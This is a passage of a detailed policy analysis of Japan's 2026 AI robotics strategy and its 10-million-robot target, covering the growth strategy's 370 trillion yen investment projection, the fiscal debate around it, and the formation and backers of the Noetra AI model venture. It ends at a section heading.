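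According to a note in the annex, the ministries assumed in their estimates that they could make full use of "the necessary policy resources", which presumably means budgets, subsidies and rule changes. Most of these were not in place in May, so the numbers are closer to what the ministries think they could achieve with everything they need than to a forecast. The note also gives them an excuse if they get less money than they wanted and miss the targets.

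The strategy allows the ministries to revise the plans as the technology develops. According to 内閣官房's *第１回AIロボティクス戦略検討会議（令和8年1月21日開催）の概要* (2026), slides from January, the ministries are to review the plans every year, and the ministries that oversee each field or buy robots for the state are responsible for carrying them out. The original idea was a plan for about ten years, but the 2040 targets run for fourteen, and most of the officials involved are likely to leave their posts before then.

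### What counts as one of the 10 million

The government wants to "introduce" 10 million robots by 2040. This could mean that 10 million robots will be in use in 2040, as most newspapers understood it, or that Japanese workplaces will have installed 10 million by then, including machines that have since worn out. The second target is easier to achieve, especially if early models last only a few years.

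The definition of a robot makes an even bigger difference. The strategy is mainly about mobile robots that can take on varied tasks, but the annex includes work for much simpler machines. One of the first jobs in retail is cleaning shop floors, for which the ministries want a small machine that fits under the shelves. The annex also includes automatic milking in farming and self-driving diggers in construction, and it mentions adding AI to existing machines as a possible direction.

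Neither the strategy nor the annex has a rule for what counts as a robot, and the ministries will need one before they can report progress. The retail target of 1.53 million looks fairly modest if floor cleaners count, because a large supermarket could use several, but it is very ambitious if only machines that can clean, stock shelves and carry boxes count. Tom's Guide's *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040* described a plan for a vast number of humanoid robots, which would be even harder to achieve.

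### From 700,000 robots a year to 2.5 million

The target requires about 700,000 new robots a year if they are spread evenly from 2027 to 2040. Japanese factories shipped roughly 210,000 industrial robots in 2017, most of them to other countries. Japan had about 300,000 industrial robots at work in 2012, after decades of buying them, and the target is more than thirty times that number. These figures are older and count industrial robots, not AI robots, but they give an idea of the scale.

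The ministries expect most of the growth to come after 2030. By 2030 they want 347,000 robots in the fields that have a target for that year, which is more than the 2012 stock of industrial robots. The number would then have to grow by about a third a year until 2040. Those fields would add about 115,000 robots in 2031 and 1.5 million in 2040. If all 18 fields grew at the same pace and reached 10 million, they would add about 2.5 million in 2040 alone, not counting replacements.

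The Japanese plan needs growth of a third a year for ten years. Sales of Japanese robots in China rose by about 32% a year, but only for five years, from 2012 to 2017, when Chinese factories were automating quickly. Shipments of robots within Japan grew by less than 4% in total between 2015 and 2020.

The plan is also hard to judge early on. Japan could meet every 2030 target and still have only about 5% of the robots planned for 2040 in the fields for which the plan gives figures. If it had only half the robots planned for 2030, it would need about two and a half more years at the planned growth rate to catch up. The growth rate in the early 2030s will therefore be better evidence of whether the plan is on track than the number of robots in 2030.

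### Patrolling and carrying first

The ministries divide the work they want robots to do into patrolling, moving things and "finger work". Robots are to patrol and move things by 2030, because these tasks mostly need wheels or legs and an arm, and small improvements to existing technology might be enough.

The ministries chose eight tasks that come up in many fields, all of which involve patrolling or moving things. For each task, they picked places where companies have already begun to develop or use robots, and listed other places to follow by 2030.

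| Task | First places, within a year or two | Examples of later places |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection outdoors | Security patrols, measuring on building sites | Bridges, forest roads, disaster sites |
| Inspection indoors | Security patrols | Hotels, care homes |
| Carrying outdoors | Short trips on construction sites | Parcel deliveries, shipyards |
| Carrying indoors | Factories and warehouses | Hotel luggage, meals in care homes |
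| Cleaning | Shop floors | Building sites, cattle sheds, care home rooms |
| Loading and stacking | Warehouses | Factories, military stores |
| Handling goods | Picking boxes in warehouses, stocking drinks in shops | Harvesting crops, sorting waste |
| Welding, painting and machining | Welding and painting in factories | Shipyards |

The eight tasks are broader than their names suggest. The annex counts weeding as outdoor inspection and milking cows as indoor carrying, so a robot that can do one job within a task can't necessarily do the others.

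Developers are meant to solve the easiest version of a task first and then add one difficulty at a time. Indoor carrying starts in warehouses and factories, where the floors are fairly flat and the staff know about the robot. The robot needs to find its way and avoid people and other robots. In a hotel it also has to call the lift, cross small steps and cope with guests who stop in front of it or leave bags in the corridor. In a care home it has to do all of this around frail people who can't easily move aside.

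This order is sensible because each step builds on the one before. A lift connection that works in a hotel should work in a care home with the same kind of lift. But a better AI model won't fix many of the remaining problems, which differ from building to building. The annex lists blind spots in hotel Wi-Fi, doors that somebody has to open by hand, and the cost of connecting robots to each hotel's booking system.

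In many fields, robots would start with secondary tasks. On building sites, they would carry materials, take measurements and clean up, so that skilled workers could spend more time on skilled work. In hotels, they would carry luggage and watch for intruders, and later clean guest rooms. Nearly 62% of supermarket companies reported a shortage of part-time till staff, but robots would start by handling drinks and cleaning floors, and serving customers at the till is planned for after 2030.

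### Finger work after about 2030

The ministries use "finger work" to mean tasks that need dexterity, a sense of how hard to press, and judgement about objects that are never in quite the same position. Their examples are pinching, kneading and fitting parts together. Unlike the early tasks, these have to be done well and quickly. Engineers can already program conventional robots to do some of them, but this takes too much time and money for most businesses.

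To do many kinds of work with its fingers, a robot needs a hand with several fingers and software that controls the hand and arm together. The ministries plan to build special datasets and AI models for precise work, and want research to start now so that robots can begin doing such jobs around 2030.

The annex doesn't divide the targets for 2040 by task, so it is impossible to say exactly how many robots depend on finger work. The lists of later jobs give a rough idea:

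- Security depends on it least. The ministries have not yet named any later tasks for this field, though a robot on patrol may have to open a door or check a lock.
- In logistics, most of the work is moving boxes. Packing and picking out single items of many kinds come later.
- Retail needs it for cleaning equipment and working at the till, and probably for preparing some food.
- Construction needs it for most of the skilled trades, but there is a lot of carrying and digging to do first.
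- In small-batch manufacturing, the later jobs are assembly, packing and changing over a machine between products. Changeovers are a large part of the work in a factory that makes a little of everything.
- In care, nearly everything that involves touching a resident comes later, including washing, dressing, feeding and help with the toilet. Even putting a meal on a resident's table requires finger work.

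Manufacturing and care look the most dependent, and together they account for 2.9 million robots, more than 40% of the published total. The lack of a 2030 target for care is consistent with this. Care robots are to start by keeping records, carrying meals and cleaning rooms, and the ministries evidently didn't want to estimate how many care homes would buy robots for those tasks.

Some factories may be able to avoid the problem. The ministries also want small manufacturers to buy machine tools that combine several steps and use a robot to load and unload parts, which would reduce changeovers. This would require much less dexterity than having a robot hand copy what a worker does now. It is also the traditional Japanese approach to automation, in which engineers design the surroundings to suit the machine.

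### What robots could do by late 2026

In May, the ministries reported that the mobile robots available still needed a lot of preparation and occasional help from staff. A robot might stop because it had lost track of its position, or keep making detours because it had misjudged whether it could fit through a gap. The annex shows object-handling robots from Figure AI, an American company, and Galbot, a Chinese one. The ministries said that most of the jobs such robots were beginning to do involved only grasping and letting go, and that a robot that failed could usually try again.

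The ministries wrote this in March and left it almost unchanged in May, so parts of it may have been out of date by December. AI models have improved quickly in 2026, but little public evidence from Japanese workplaces shows how much of that progress has reached robots that do ordinary jobs.

One trial took place at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes a photograph of D1, a wheeled humanoid, carrying dishes there on a tray. This fits the ministries' timetable, in which carrying dishes along a corridor is one of the early tasks. But a photograph can't show how often staff had to step in or whether the robot saved them time.

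Food factories have gone further with a different kind of machine, one that fills trays with prepared dishes. In a March 2025 report on a METI programme, the Japan Robot Association describes work with eight food companies on such robots for noodles, fried food, sushi and other dishes. The work on noodle dishes included installing the system in a factory. The developers also made two new robots, one to add spring onions and another to add small packets.

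Here engineers broke the job of arranging food neatly, which seems to need fingers, into small steps and built a machine for each. This can work well in a factory that makes thousands of the same lunch box, but the new strategy is supposed to move away from this approach because a robot that adds spring onions can't do much else. When the ministries write the plan for food, they will have to decide whether such machines count towards the target.

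Security companies already use patrol robots, but according to the annex there is no objective measure of how much labour they save. The ministries plan to develop one that covers how often a person has to help the robot, how many real problems it notices and how many false alarms it raises. Such a measure would be valuable in every field, because a robot that often needs help saves little labour but would still count towards the 10 million.

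Robots that mark floor positions and measure finished work on building sites are close to the market, and some power stations and industrial plants have begun to use robots and drones for inspections. The annex has no results for these either.

### Robots for the police

In March, the policing plan covered only disasters and attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical materials. Robots would look for survivors and measure and clean up contamination. This would keep officers out of danger and is probably the least controversial use of robots in the annex.

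In May the police added ordinary patrols, which are to begin by 2030. The technologies they need include a way to detect suspicious behaviour as well as suspicious objects. They want robots to help control crowds, dispose of bombs and search for particular people while on patrol after 2030. The police say this is partly because the shrinking population makes it harder to keep enough officers in the countryside.

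The main legal question the police raise about patrol robots is impersonation. Residents have to be sure that a patrol robot belongs to the police, so the police want to publicise what the robots look like and what they are for. The pages on policing don't mention privacy, although the annex has measures on camera images in hotels and personal data in care homes. Privacy seems a more serious issue for a robot that watches passers-by and searches for individuals.

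Policing has no target for the number of robots, and any target would probably be small. Only public bodies would buy these machines, which keeps prices high, and the police suggest that agencies could share them.

### Robots for the Self-Defense Forces

The defence ministry expects to have fewer personnel as the population falls, and wants robots that can work in the same spaces as people. It was already testing remote monitoring for guarding bases and automation in supply depots. By 2030 it wants robots to patrol bases, store and load supplies, carry them short distances, and gather information and search for people after major earthquakes.

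Most of these jobs are deliberately close to civilian ones, because the ministry hopes that companies will develop robots for both markets and that civilian sales will make the military versions better and cheaper. To help companies without revealing secrets, it plans to give them simplified scenarios to test their robots against.

The later tasks are less clearly defined. They include long-distance transport, maintenance, rescue, dangerous work and "support activities" for personnel. The annex does not list the use of weapons as a task, but "support activities" could cover a lot. The ministry says that such support and work in contaminated areas will need review under international and Japanese law.

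## June 2026: the growth strategy and the $2.3 trillion figure

When the ministries set their robot targets in May 2026, they assumed budgets and subsidies that mostly did not exist yet. The growth strategy that the government presented in June projects 10.5 trillion yen of investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040, out of more than 370 trillion yen for all its fields.

### Seventeen fields and 62 products

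Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. She argues that Japan is as able to innovate as other countries but invests too little at home, partly because earlier governments were too austere. Her Council for Japan's Growth Strategy first met on 10 November 2025, according to its minutes.

The strategy covers 17 fields:

- AI and semiconductors, digital technology and cybersecurity, telecommunications, and quantum technology
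- defence, aviation and space, the ocean, and shipbuilding
- materials, biotechnology, and drugs and advanced medicine
- energy, and nuclear fusion
- disaster prevention, port logistics, food technology, and content such as games and anime

Within these fields the government chose 62 products and technologies. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Outline of the Japan’s Growth Strategy* (2026) lists three criteria: whether Japan needs the product for its economic security, whether the product could sell abroad, and how innovative the technology is. The 62 include physical AI, perovskite solar cells, submarine cables and manga.

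Each field had its own working group. The one for AI and semiconductors began on 12 February 2026 with a paper by the Cabinet Office and METI, *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026). When the council discussed the draft roadmap on 10 March, officials were still working out the investment for each product. Goushi Kataoka, a council member and economist at PwC Consulting, asked them to judge the results by profits, new markets and productivity instead of by the amount invested.

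The total of 370 trillion yen came out on 24 June. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, welcomed the figure but warned against it circulating without its context. Within a day, the Business Times' *Japan’s PM Takaichi unveils 370 trillion yen long-term spending plan* (2026) described the figure, a projection of public and private investment, as government spending.

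### What the 370 trillion yen includes

The official source is the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*, a short document with a table of all 62 products. It covers investment, mainly inside Japan, over the fifteen years to fiscal 2040.

Officials asked the main companies and industry groups for each product how much they planned to invest if the government carried out its roadmap, then added up the answers. For distant years, and for markets with many smaller companies, they extended the figures using growth rates and trends. They estimated the state's part using what the Cabinet Office calls "mechanical" assumptions about how involved the government would be at each stage, from research to mass production.

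The Cabinet Office did not publish the split between public and private money. The closest substitute is a simulation its economists presented on 24 June, in which the state spends an extra 10 trillion yen a year. That would total 140 trillion yen from fiscal 2027 to 2040, or 38% of the 370 trillion. But some of this money would go to regional projects and other purposes outside the 62 products, and the simulation leaves out a separate budget for fields vital to economic security. Takaichi also described the 10 trillion as an example, not a limit. The public share could therefore be well above or below 38%.

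It is also impossible to tell how much of the investment is new, because officials did not subtract what companies would have invested anyway. Games account for 24.5 trillion yen by fiscal 2033, more than twice the figure for physical AI, and Japan's game companies would surely have spent much of that without a growth strategy. The warship entry is about 340 billion yen that was already in the fiscal 2026 budget. Companies also had a reason to give high figures, since large investment plans make a product look more worth supporting.

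Spread over fifteen years, 370 trillion yen is about 25 trillion a year. That is about a tenth of the 250 trillion a year that the government wants private companies to invest in Japan by fiscal 2040, including research as well as factories and equipment. In the June version of the table, *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額*, the annual target was 200 trillion. The government had raised it to 250 trillion by 21 July, but the 370 trillion figure stayed the same.

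### From 370 trillion yen to one AI model

Each sum in the table is part of the one above it. The dollar figures use a rate of 158.5 yen to the dollar, roughly the rate on 20 August 2026. The $2.3 trillion figure that Reuters reported on 20 June implies a rate of about 160.

| | Trillion yen | Dollars | Share of total | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 fields | Over 370 | 2.3 trillion | 100% | Public and private, to fiscal 2040 |
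| AI and semiconductors | 101.6 | 640 billion | 27% | Public and private, to fiscal 2040 |
| Physical AI | 10.5 | 66 billion | 2.8% | Public and private, to fiscal 2040 |
| Domestic AI model | About 1 | 6 billion | 0.3% | Public, over five years |
| Award of June 2026 to Noetra and AIST | 0.39 | 2.4 billion | 0.1% | Public |

Semiconductors make up 68 trillion of the 101.6 trillion yen, and vertical AI another 23.1 trillion. Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*, called the whole sum an "AI chip push", but a third of it is for AI and robots. The sum excludes data centres, which come under digital technology, together with batteries, at 32.7 trillion yen.

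The Prime Minister's Office's figure of 80 trillion yen for physical AI and chips is the sum of 10.5 trillion and 68 trillion, rounded up. Takaichi said on 24 June that Japan would prompt this investment by building its domestic multimodal model. That overstates the model's role, because most of the 68 trillion would go on chips that data centres, cars and other industries need whether or not Noetra succeeds.

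The government also expects physical AI to have an "economic ripple effect" of 144.4 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, nearly fourteen times the 10.5 trillion yen investment. Officials started with the investment and the extra production they hope will follow from it, then used a statistical table of what industries buy from each other to add suppliers' orders and the spending of the extra income. The total is therefore not a return on the investment, and most of it depends on the robots selling.

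### What 10 million robots would cost

If the average robot cost 3 million yen (about $19,000), ten million robots would cost 30 trillion yen, nearly three times the projected investment in physical AI. The 3 million yen figure is an assumption, chosen to fall between the prices of Unitree's humanoid (about 900,000 yen) and the planned care robot AIREC (at least 10 million yen).

The real gap is larger, because the 10.5 trillion yen has to pay for much more than robots. According to the roadmap, *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026), the money covers research on robots and on parts such as motors and sensors, factories to build both, the development of AI models, and purchases of robots by companies and public bodies. Spending all of it on purchases would provide 1.05 million yen for each of the 10 million robots, and spending half would provide 525,000 yen.

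Workplaces would have to add about 2.5 million robots in 2040 alone, which would cost 7.5 trillion yen at 3 million yen each. These sums exclude installation, repairs and replacements.

Some robots may be counted under other products in the strategy. The table lists 0.6 trillion yen for next-generation warehouses, 1.2 trillion for food machinery and 11.6 trillion for advanced medical care using AI, robotics and other new devices. But these sums also cover a lot of other equipment, and the table has no similar entry that could include robots for shops, building sites or small factories.

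The mismatch probably arises because officials based the robot target on what workplaces could use if everything went well, and the investment figure mainly on what companies said they planned to spend. Few supermarkets, for example, have already planned robot purchases for 2038. The roadmap's pages on physical AI refer to the AI Robotics Strategy but do not mention the target of 10 million robots. Either the government expects most of the robots to be very cheap, or its investment projection is too small for its target.

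Buyers would have to pay most of the difference, and many could afford to if the robots worked well. A 3-million-yen robot that lasts five years costs 600,000 yen a year before maintenance. An employer who pays 1,200 yen an hour would recover that cost if the robot saved 500 hours of work a year, or about ten hours a week. A warehouse robot could easily do that, unless staff had to spend ten hours a week helping it.

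Care homes can't pass on the cost so easily. Their 700,000 robots would cost 2.1 trillion yen at the same price, and much of that would have to come from taxes, insurance premiums or residents.

### Chips and Rapidus

Japan has spent far more on semiconductors than on robots or AI models. Its companies once had about half of the world chip market and now have less than a tenth. In the roadmap, the government blames the decline on, among other things, trade friction with the United States, slow digitalisation at home and a habit of trying to do everything within Japan. This last reason is in some tension with the government's funding of a sovereign AI model, which may be why officials stress foreign partners so much.

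*国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), a set of proposals from JEITA, the electronics industry's association, dates the current chip policy to 2022. The government first attracted TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to Kumamoto in southern Japan. It then backed Rapidus, a new Japanese company that wants to make some of the world's most advanced chips in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. JEITA, whose members benefit from the subsidies, is pleased with the results and contrasts them with earlier chip policies, which critics mocked as late, small and unrealistic.

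Rapidus is the closest precedent for Noetra. Eight large companies, including SoftBank, NEC and Sony, founded it in 2022, but the state took on most of the cost. By spring 2025 METI had approved up to about 1.7 trillion yen for it. In November 2024, the government had promised at least 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. Spending 1 trillion yen on a domestic AI model is not unusual by these standards.

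By May 2026, Rapidus had made a prototype 2-nanometre chip. This was an achievement for a company less than four years old, and evidence that such projects can produce something. But a prototype doesn't show that Rapidus can make chips in large numbers, with few defects, at a price customers will pay. TSMC had done all of that elsewhere before it came to Kumamoto. Noetra will face a similar test, since training a model is easier than persuading companies to use it instead of an American or Chinese one.

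The government wants sales of chips made in Japan to rise from about 5 trillion yen to 15 trillion by 2030 and 40 trillion by 2040. Robots are supposed to help by creating demand for sensors and control chips, in which Japanese companies are still fairly strong.

### A budget category with no ceiling

Japanese ministries normally have to keep their budget requests under a ceiling. For the growth strategy, Takaichi's government created a "Strong and Prosperous Japan" investment framework that has no ceiling. Ministries can request as much as they think they need, or request an item without naming a sum. The finance ministry and the cabinet then decide how much to grant.

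The government also wants to plan this spending over several years. It has often paid for new technology through supplementary budgets, which it passes during the year and companies find hard to predict. GENIAC's first funding came this way. Takaichi plans to keep supplementary budgets for urgent needs and put regular programmes into the main budget. She also wants to relax a rule that normally limits the money in special-purpose funds to three years' worth. This could matter to a project like Noetra's, which is due to run for five years but is funded yearly.

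For fields vital to economic security, the government will use a separate special account and "bridge bonds", which let it borrow now and repay the debt from a designated source of future revenue. Japan's bonds for cutting carbon emissions are similar, with future emissions charges as the source. As of 20 August, the government had not explained where the money would come from this time or how large the framework would be, according to Jiji Press' *FOCUS* (2026).

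The fiscal 2027 budget is the first under the new system. Requests reached a record 143.07 trillion yen, compared with an initial budget of 122.31 trillion yen for fiscal 2026, according to Xinhua's *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD* (4 September 2026).

| Fiscal 2027 requests | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| All ministries | 143.07 |
| Debt service | 36.64 |
| Health, labour and welfare ministry | 36.58 |
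| Defence ministry | 8.84 |
| METI | 5.70 |
| New investment framework, all ministries | 12 |
| METI's part of the framework | 4.53 |

METI put nearly four-fifths of its request into the category without a ceiling. Its 5.70 trillion yen includes an unspecified amount for AI robots and the domestic model, but also has to pay for chips and much else. The 12 trillion yen for the whole framework exceeds the 10 trillion a year in the government's simulation, though the cabinet may well cut it. The cabinet plans to settle the draft budget by the end of December 2026 and have parliament pass it by the end of March 2027.

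On 6 November the government chose 28 priority items, according to *Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments* (2026). If all 28 are among the 62 products, more than half of the products were not chosen.

### The "Honebuto shock"

Investors reacted badly to the plan. In late June, the government presented the draft of its yearly budget policy document, nicknamed "Honebuto" ("big-boned"). Investors responded by selling Japanese government bonds because they expected the state to borrow more. The yield on ten-year bonds briefly reached 2.9% on 9 July, the highest in about 30 years, and came close to 2.95% in August. Some feared a repeat of what happened in Britain in 2022, when Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them.

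AI spending was only one cause. Takaichi also wanted to cut the consumption tax on food temporarily and spend more on defence. The draft also called it "very important" for the Bank of Japan to run an appropriate monetary policy, which investors took as pressure not to raise interest rates. Before the cabinet approved the document on 21 July, the government added a footnote citing the law that protects the central bank's independence.

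The government answers that it can pay for its plans with higher tax revenue, cuts to subsidies and tax breaks, and non-tax revenue. Earlier governments' main fiscal goal was to cover all spending except debt service without new borrowing. Takaichi's government instead mainly wants debt to fall steadily relative to GDP, which can happen even while debt grows, as long as the economy grows faster.

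Higher interest rates are already adding to the government's costs. The finance ministry calculated debt service for fiscal 2027 at an assumed rate of 3.8%, up from 3% the year before. Debt service will take three times as much money as all the requests under the new framework combined.

### The case for spending

Even some of the plan's critics agree that Japan needs more investment. Keiji Kanda and Koki Akimoto, economists at the Daiwa securities group's research arm, looked at the draft policy in *Key Takeaways from the Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management* (2026). In the longer Japanese version, they estimate that Japanese companies have about 290 trillion yen less equipment and other capital than would maximise their profits. The equipment is also older, averaging 14.1 years compared with 12.5 in the other G7 countries.

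Takuji Aida, an economist at Crédit Agricole and a member of the growth council, made the argument for borrowing in slides for the council in April. A government can replace old bonds with new ones indefinitely, he argued, so the real cost of an investment is the interest, not the repayment. Any project that brings in more than the interest is therefore worth doing. The logic is sound if officials can tell in advance which projects will do that, but fewer projects do as interest rates rise.

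Eiji Hashimoto, the head of Nippon Steel, told the June meeting that the government should lead at least the early stage of projects too risky for companies. Physical AI fits this description fairly well, given the deadlock between robot makers and buyers.

### Faster productivity growth than America's

The government's promise that debt will fall relative to GDP depends on how much faster the economy grows. Kanda and Akimoto break down the Cabinet Office's three scenarios. Potential growth, in per cent a year, is the rate the economy can sustain without overheating. Productivity here means growth that does not come from more workers or equipment.

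| | 2021–25 | 2036–40, little change | 2036–40, middle scenario | 2036–40, government's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Equipment and other capital | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Labour | –0.2 | –0.4 | –0.2 | –0.2 |
| Potential growth | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Debt relative to GDP | – | Rises from about 2030 | Rises from the mid-2030s | Falls fairly steadily |

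Takaichi says that Japan lacks investment, not innovation. But in the scenario she is aiming for, about two-thirds of the extra growth comes from higher productivity and less than a third directly from more capital. American productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies used their workers and machines, grew by only 0.8% a year from 2021 to 2025, and Japan's would have to grow almost twice as fast.

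The middle scenario is more worrying for the government. In it, companies make the planned investments and productivity still grows faster than in the United States, but debt starts to rise relative to GDP in the mid-2030s. Kanda and Akimoto think this is because the average interest rate on the debt overtakes economic growth as old low-interest bonds come due. Because Japan's debt is about twice its GDP, an interest rate one percentage point above growth raises the ratio of debt to GDP by about two percentage points a year, unless the government offsets this with a surplus before interest payments.

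AI could make the forecast less far-fetched. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo and a council member, said in June that the Cabinet Office's estimate did not yet include the latest progress in AI agents and programming. AI has advanced a good deal since then. But most of the economic gains would come from Japanese companies using AI software, regardless of who makes the model.

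In *積極財政と経済成長* (2026), Keio University economist Keiichiro Kobayashi says public spending on research can raise growth. But if the state's finances get worse first, he says, the government has to cut that spending to control its debt, and the country gets neither growth nor sound finances. He says a government that wants to spend first therefore needs a "plan B" for raising money if growth does not come. Takaichi's government has promised to review its programmes regularly and drop those that attract little investment, which would reduce spending on failures but does not address a general shortfall in growth.

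### Picking winners

Other economists are more concerned about the government choosing which fields to invest in. Noriko Endo, a professor at Waseda University, told the June meeting that the government cannot force companies to invest in its chosen fields. She wanted the government to concentrate on rules that make it easier for new companies to replace old ones. In *【1分解説】戦略17分野の官民370兆円投資とは？*, Yoshiki 新家 (2026) points out that technology changes so quickly in fields such as AI that a promising choice today may not stay ahead.

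Japan has had bad experiences with this. Toshihiro Nagahama, who sits on the economic council and works at 第一ライフ資産運用経済研究所, a life insurer's research institute, cites the Cool Japan Fund, a state-backed fund for selling Japanese culture abroad that built up large losses. He wants strict targets, clauses that make companies repay subsidies if they fail to deliver, and a plan for ending support. But he is not against the framework, and in June he worried that budget officials would attach so many conditions that companies could no longer count on the money.

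At that meeting, Miku Hirano, who runs the AI company Cinnamon, proposed that the government quickly stop funding projects that fail, as venture capitalists do. About three-quarters of start-ups never return their investors' money, she said, and venture capital works because investors expect this and soon cut off the failures. To do this, the government would need to decide in advance who can declare that a project has missed its goals, and by what standard. Hirano did not want to apply the approach to everything, because an industry essential for security may take decades to rebuild once it is gone. She also expected vertical AI to pay off within a few years and physical AI to take longer, so officials should not judge both at the same time.

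Noetra's project is hard to classify under this scheme because METI supports it partly for security, which is a reason to be patient, and partly for growth, which is a reason to stop early if it falls behind. Matsuo wanted many companies, including start-ups, to enter physical AI, but METI gave its largest award for a domestic AI model to a single company led by four large ones. If Noetra does badly, its backers can still say that Japan needs its own model, and the government will find it much harder to withdraw than a venture capitalist would.

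## December 2025 to June 2026: how Noetra was formed and funded

The Yomiuri, a national newspaper, published the first report about Noetra in December 2025, before the company existed and before the government had invited bids for the domestic model. It described a draft plan for SoftBank and more than ten other companies to set up an AI developer the following spring. Six months after the report, Noetra and AIST won NEDO's competition to build the model.

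### The "3 trillion yen" project

The Yomiuri put the cost at about 3 trillion yen. *Japan to launch USD 19Bln National AI Project*, the version of the story in the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior, gave this as the price of a national AI system, but only about 1 trillion yen of it was public money, which the government intended to spend over five years from fiscal 2026. SoftBank planned to spend the other 2 trillion over six years on building and running its own data centres.

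SoftBank was already building two of these, in Tomakomai on Hokkaido and in Sakai near Osaka. It expected to earn the money back from the demand for computing that a national AI would create. The 2 trillion yen was therefore a commercial investment by SoftBank, not a contribution to the new company.

The rest of the report was fairly accurate. Its figure of more than 300 billion yen for the first year became 387.3 billion, and its figure of about 100 engineers is still the plan.

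### A new company and a new name

NEDO opened its competition on 24 March, with bids due on 22 April. On 12 April, Jiji Press's *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* reported that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had established the company under the name Nihon AI Kiban Moderu Kaihatsu ("Japan AI Foundation Model Development"). It planned to seek government support, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026) reported that NEDO was already putting about 1 trillion yen into the venture, although NEDO was still accepting bids.

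By 30 June the company had become Noetra. NEDO gave both names when it published the result that day.

Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) is dated 16 June but describes Noetra's selection as having already happened, two weeks before the minister announced it. Preferred Networks may have known the result early, since NEDO's judges had met on 3 June, but it would hardly have announced it before the minister did. The date is probably a mistake for 16 July, when Noetra announced its investors.

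### Forty-four owners

In April each of the four founders held more than 10% of the company, and several other firms were negotiating to buy smaller stakes. By 16 July Noetra had 44 investors. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* counted 44 in addition to the founders, but the founders are on Noetra's own list, so there are 40 others. Noetra named 42 of the 44:

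| Kind of company | Investors |
|---|---|
| Founders | SoftBank, NEC, Sony, Honda |
| AI, telecoms and internet | Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, Matsuo Institute, KDDI Research, Rakuten |
| Robots, machine tools and automation | Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, DMG Mori, Okuma, Yamazaki Mazak |
| Electronics, IT and instruments | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, Sharp, Oki, Murata, Shimadzu, Tokyo Electron |
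| Steel, chemicals, energy and other industry | Nippon Steel, JFE Steel, Kobe Steel, Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, Daikin, JERA, TOPPAN |
| Building and logistics | Kajima, Daiwa House, SG Holdings |
| Banks and insurers | Mizuho, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance |

This list is strong for factories because it includes Japan's best-known makers of industrial robots and machine tools, which have the machines and much of the data needed for a model for factory robots. It is much weaker for the other places where the government wants robots. It includes no supermarket chain or care company, although the targets for retail and care total more than 2.2 million robots.

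Honda is the only carmaker on the list. Toyota, Japan's largest, is missing, and so is NTT, which develops its own language model. Either could be one of the two investors that Noetra didn't name, but it would be odd to leave such a large company off a list of major participants. Toyota's Frontier Research Center has, however, begun joint research on physical AI with Preferred Networks, according to Asia Times. The two plan tests with robots after Preferred Networks launches its next AI processors in 2027.

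Noetra did not disclose the size of each stake or the amounts invested in its July announcement, so it is impossible to tell whether the founders together still hold a majority, or whether a typical investor has put in enough to care much about the outcome.

SoftBank appears to have the most influence, because Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, comes from there. Reports differ on whether he still works for it. Asia Times described him in early July as a senior executive officer at SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms company. Later that month The Next Web, drawing on a Reuters interview with him, wrote that he had left SoftBank after years of building language models there. He may have resigned between the two reports, or only left his old job within the company.

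### What the founders bring and want

SoftBank brings engineers and computing. It also has the most direct way to profit, because it sells the computing that Noetra needs in large amounts. Noetra will start on computers run by providers in Japan before it builds its own centre with Nvidia. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Nikkei, places that centre in Sakai, where SoftBank has one of its two sites. Some of the public money could therefore go to SoftBank, one of Noetra's owners, as payment for services.

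SoftBank's parent company also led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, as SiliconANGLE pointed out. It can still support Noetra, but it stands to gain even if Japanese companies keep using American models.

NEC has built language models from scratch and installs and runs AI systems for customers. Its president, Takayuki Morita, wants to use Noetra's model as a base for more specialised ones, including some for physical AI. NEC could sell these to the businesses and local governments that already buy its cotomi products.

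Sony hopes to apply what it learns to its entertainment and semiconductor businesses. Its president, Hiroki Totoki, stressed that chips are important for physical AI, and Sony makes the image sensors used in many machines. Better robots would probably help its sensor business regardless of who built them.

Honda offers its manufacturing experience and wants to use the results in vehicles and robots. SiliconANGLE, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Honda would be the first company to use the model, in self-driving cars. These cars don't count towards the 10 million robots, so although METI is funding the model for robots, its first commercial use may be in cars.

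Preferred Networks may matter as much to Noetra as any of the four core firms, though it is not one of them. Its chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, leads the model's development, and it is lending Noetra engineers from its PLaMo team, including the team's leader, Daisuke Tanaka. Okanohara comes from a much smaller firm than Noetra's president, who is from SoftBank.

### A commission, not a subsidy

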